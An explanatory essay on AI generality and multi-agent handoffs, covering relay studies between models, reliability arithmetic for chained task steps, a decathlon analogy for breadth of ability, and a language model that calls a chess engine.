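Relay runners pass on the same baton they received, but an AI model that takes over from another usually receives a record or summary of the earlier work, which can mislead it.

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, measured how such handovers affect quality and cost on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems that OpenAI has stopped using because of contamination. A cheaper model started each job, and a stronger model from the same company took over partway through with the full record of its work. With Anthropic's models, the cheaper one alone solved 60.7% of the problems, the stronger one alone 79.2%, and the pair 69.2%. The pair also cost more than twice as much as the stronger model alone, so discarding the unfinished work and restarting with the stronger model would have cost less and solved more problems. With OpenAI's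 models, the pair also recovered less than half of the difference in quality between the two models, though it cost less than the stronger model alone.

*AgentBaton* (2026) found that stronger models did better when they received a weaker model's edited files without the record of how it had produced them. When weaker models took over from stronger ones, removing the record made them do worse. The best way to pass on the record also depended on which model was taking over.

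*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to testing a relay race between AI agents. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In the relay, eight agents each played one life and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. Liu compared them with one agent that played all eight lives and remembered everything. Each comparison used the same model throughout, so differences in skill couldn't explain the results. For all six models tested, the relay agents learned less than the single agent, ending about where it had been after two and a half to four lives.

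Two more versions of the relay helped explain the loss. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores out of 5 in the last four lives, on the ten worlds where its relay lost most.

| What the agent had to go on | Score |
|---|---|
| a note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| a note based on the full record of earlier lives | 3.47 |
| the full record itself | 4.29 |
| its own memory of every life | 4.24 |

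Changing the agent caused no loss. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one, because an observation that made no sense to one agent was dropped before another could use it. The ten worlds exaggerate the loss, which was only 0.64 points across all 56. An earlier study found that chains of people learned unfamiliar video games about as well as individuals with unlimited lives, but the games were different, so this doesn't show that people are better at passing on what they learn.

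### A long task as a chain

When one worker has to get every step of a task right, reliability matters more than speed. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all ten is:

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

Suppose one step is unlike anything the worker has practised and succeeds only half the time:

0.95^9 × 0.5 ≈ 32%

The worker's average success rate per step has fallen only from 95% to 90.5%, but the chance of finishing has almost halved. Even if the other nine steps were perfect, the worker would still fail half the time. This is a good reason to care about evenness as well as average performance.

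Steps are independent if the result of one doesn't change the chance of success on any other, and often they aren't. If 5% of jobs fail at every step and the rest succeed at every step, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole task. Errors can also make later steps harder, which would lower the chance of finishing.

The calculation also assumes that nobody notices and corrects a mistake. Suppose the worker spots half of the failed steps and retries each once, with the same chance of success as before. The chance of finishing the task with the weak step rises from 32% to 49%.

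Agents have difficulty noticing mistakes they inherit from other agents. In Liu's relay, when a GPT-6.1 Sol agent inherited a note that stated a rule wrongly, it corrected the rule in its own note 16% of the time and repeated the error 60% of the time, though such errors were fairly rare. Having a central agent check the work can help. By Kim and colleagues' measure, teams with a central checker amplified errors 4.4 times, compared with 17.2 times for teams whose agents worked separately without checks. Those agents worked in parallel, so the figures don't apply directly to a relay.

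### The decathlon

A decathlete competes in ten events over two days for a combined score. In the TechRadar opinion piece *Paris Olympics 2024* (2024), Andy Wilson of Dropbox asks whether AI will come to resemble a decathlete or a team of specialised athletes. He expects that a general model, like a decathlete, would struggle to match specialists at any one event, while a network of specialist products would need sophisticated coordination.

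*I-athlon* (Adams, Banavar and Campbell, 2016) proposed a test based on the decathlon. Its events would cover abilities such as planning, understanding video and translation. Programs would generate and score the questions, and each system would receive one of five grades per event, four based on human performance and a fifth for anything better. Decathletes compete against one another, not against specialists as the paper says. Comparing a language model with Stockfish is more like entering a decathlete in the Olympic 100 metres.

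A weakness does much less damage when points are added up than it does in a chain. A decathlete who scores 900 in nine events and nothing in the pole vault has 8,100 points and beats one who scores 800 in all ten. If the events were steps in one task, and a score of 900 meant a 90% chance of completing a step, the first athlete would never finish and the second would finish about 11% of the time. Fourati's means, which penalise weak areas, fall between these two ways of scoring.

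Decathletes also know the ten events years in advance and train for all of them, so a high total shows breadth only within an athlete's training focus. An eleventh event announced on the morning of the competition would be a better test for a generality gap.

But practice in one event can improve performance in others, which the relay arithmetic leaves out. Sprint training helps with the long jump and the hurdles as well as the 100 metres. Commenters on the essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* discuss whether people have a "sports quotient", a general athletic ability like the general factor in mental tests. One points out that a bad leg would hurt performance in almost any sport. Another replies that Olympic athletes have very different builds, because the best body for one sport is poor for another. Both can be right, since general fitness may explain much of the variation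 among ordinary people but little among champions.

Adams and colleagues worried that someone could beat a test of separate abilities with a "switch system", a set of narrow programs and a switch that picks the right one for each event. They proposed making each event draw on a few abilities at once, and perhaps using the result of one event as the input to another, which would make the decathlon a little more like a relay.

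### Would separate narrow systems lose anything?

Suppose a company replaces a general system with a hundred narrow programs that do the same tasks equally well. The company loses nothing if it will never need any other tasks done and someone always sends each request to the right program. It may even gain efficiency. In *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*, Torres Montoya (2018) argues that narrow solutions can be more efficient as long as conditions stay the same, since a program that recognises its environment and looks up a stored solution would outperform one that has to search. But he doesn't consider such a program intelligent, and like Chollet's lookup table, it would be no help in a new environment.

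Shared learning is one thing the company could lose. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 100 hours to learn, and 60 of those hours are spent learning the same reading skill. Ten separate programs need 1,000 hours of training in total, while one system needs 460, with 60 for reading and 40 for each task. After training, they perform equally well, and the difference reappears only with an eleventh such task, which takes the single system another 40 hours to learn and a new narrow program 100. The advantage would shrink or disappear if learning one task interfered with another.

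The company could also lose coordination, because many jobs need several abilities together. Ten abilities can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, so the ability to do ten tasks separately doesn't guarantee the ability to combine them. One commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* gives the example of planning an expedition like Columbus's. Narrow advisers could say how to charm royalty, inspect ships or test a crew, but someone still has to decide how much time to spend on each.

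The essay suggests that generalists could be built by connecting specialists, then considers what would happen if the connection worked badly. It rates hypothetical systems from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific ability and multiplies the three ratings to get their power. A system rated 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500. Connecting it perfectly to one rated 5, 100 and 5 would give 100, 100 and 5, or 50,000. The essay's example of a bad connection gives 21, 21 and 5, or 2,205, which is less than either system had alone. *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes a similar problem in practice, where the overhead of choosing specialists, keeping track of context between them and managing the workflow has reduced the value of specialised models.

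If a group of agents can coordinate, there is no obvious reason to deny that the group can be general. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a "patchwork" AGI made of agents with complementary skills, none of which is an AGI alone, and compares such groups to corporations. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, also expect that AGI may arrive as societies of agents. But to measure a group's generality, the test has to cover the whole group, including whatever assigns the work.

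The best mix of generalists and specialists may depend on the task. In *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026) simulated groups in which generalists could interpret many of the other members' actions and specialists only a few. Groups of generalists did better when members had to coordinate their decisions. Specialists with a few generalists as mediators did better when members had competing aims. The members were simple search programs working on mathematical problems, so the results are only suggestive for language models.

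### A language model that calls a chess engine

A language model that can run Stockfish is a small team of this kind. The model has to recognise that the user needs a chess move, describe the position to the engine, and report the engine's move. Suppose it succeeds at these steps 99%, 95% and 99% of the time, and the steps are independent. The user then receives the engine's choice for the right position about 93% of the time, and a stronger engine wouldn't raise that figure.

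*Artificial general-purpose intelligence* argues that tools shift the risk of error from the model's own ability to its choice of tool, making failures rarer but harder to diagnose. Handing a chess position to an engine can also produce hidden failures. If the model describes an impossible position, Stockfish rejects it, so the error is obvious. But if the model puts a rook on the wrong square and the position is still legal, Stockfish returns an excellent move for the wrong position, and someone has to compare that position with the original board to find the mistake.

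The model also chooses what to request from Stockfish. Suppose a player needs only a draw in the last round to win a tournament. Stockfish looks for the objectively best move without taking the tournament into account, and that move may lead to a complicated position. The model could request several good moves and recommend a safer one. That decision is part of neither chess calculation nor letter writing, and a simple switch between two programs would not make it.

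The combined system is broader than either part, since it can both write a letter and play a superhuman chess move. But Stockfish chooses the moves, so the system's chess results aren't evidence that the language model has generalised to chess. Calling the engine a thousand times doesn't improve the model's own play unless a developer trains the model on the results. Queen joins its two parts more closely, but it needed special training to do so.

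Changing the rules of chess would separate the model's contribution from the engine's. If a new rule changed how knights move, the standard Stockfish engine would be of little use, and the model would have to play unaided, adapt the engine or write a new one. Torres Montoya argues that a general system can beat a narrow one only by creating a better narrow one, so writing a strong engine for the new game would be much better evidence of generality than calling an existing engine.

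Burnell and colleagues' rule that people should have the same tools as models applies here too. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* points out that people aren't fully general reasoners without tools either, and would struggle to play seven-dimensional noughts and crosses in their heads. Evaluators could give people and models the same engine, programming tools and time, then compare how well each group plays under the old and new rules. The people would need to be programmers, or the test would mostly measure who already knew how to change the engine.
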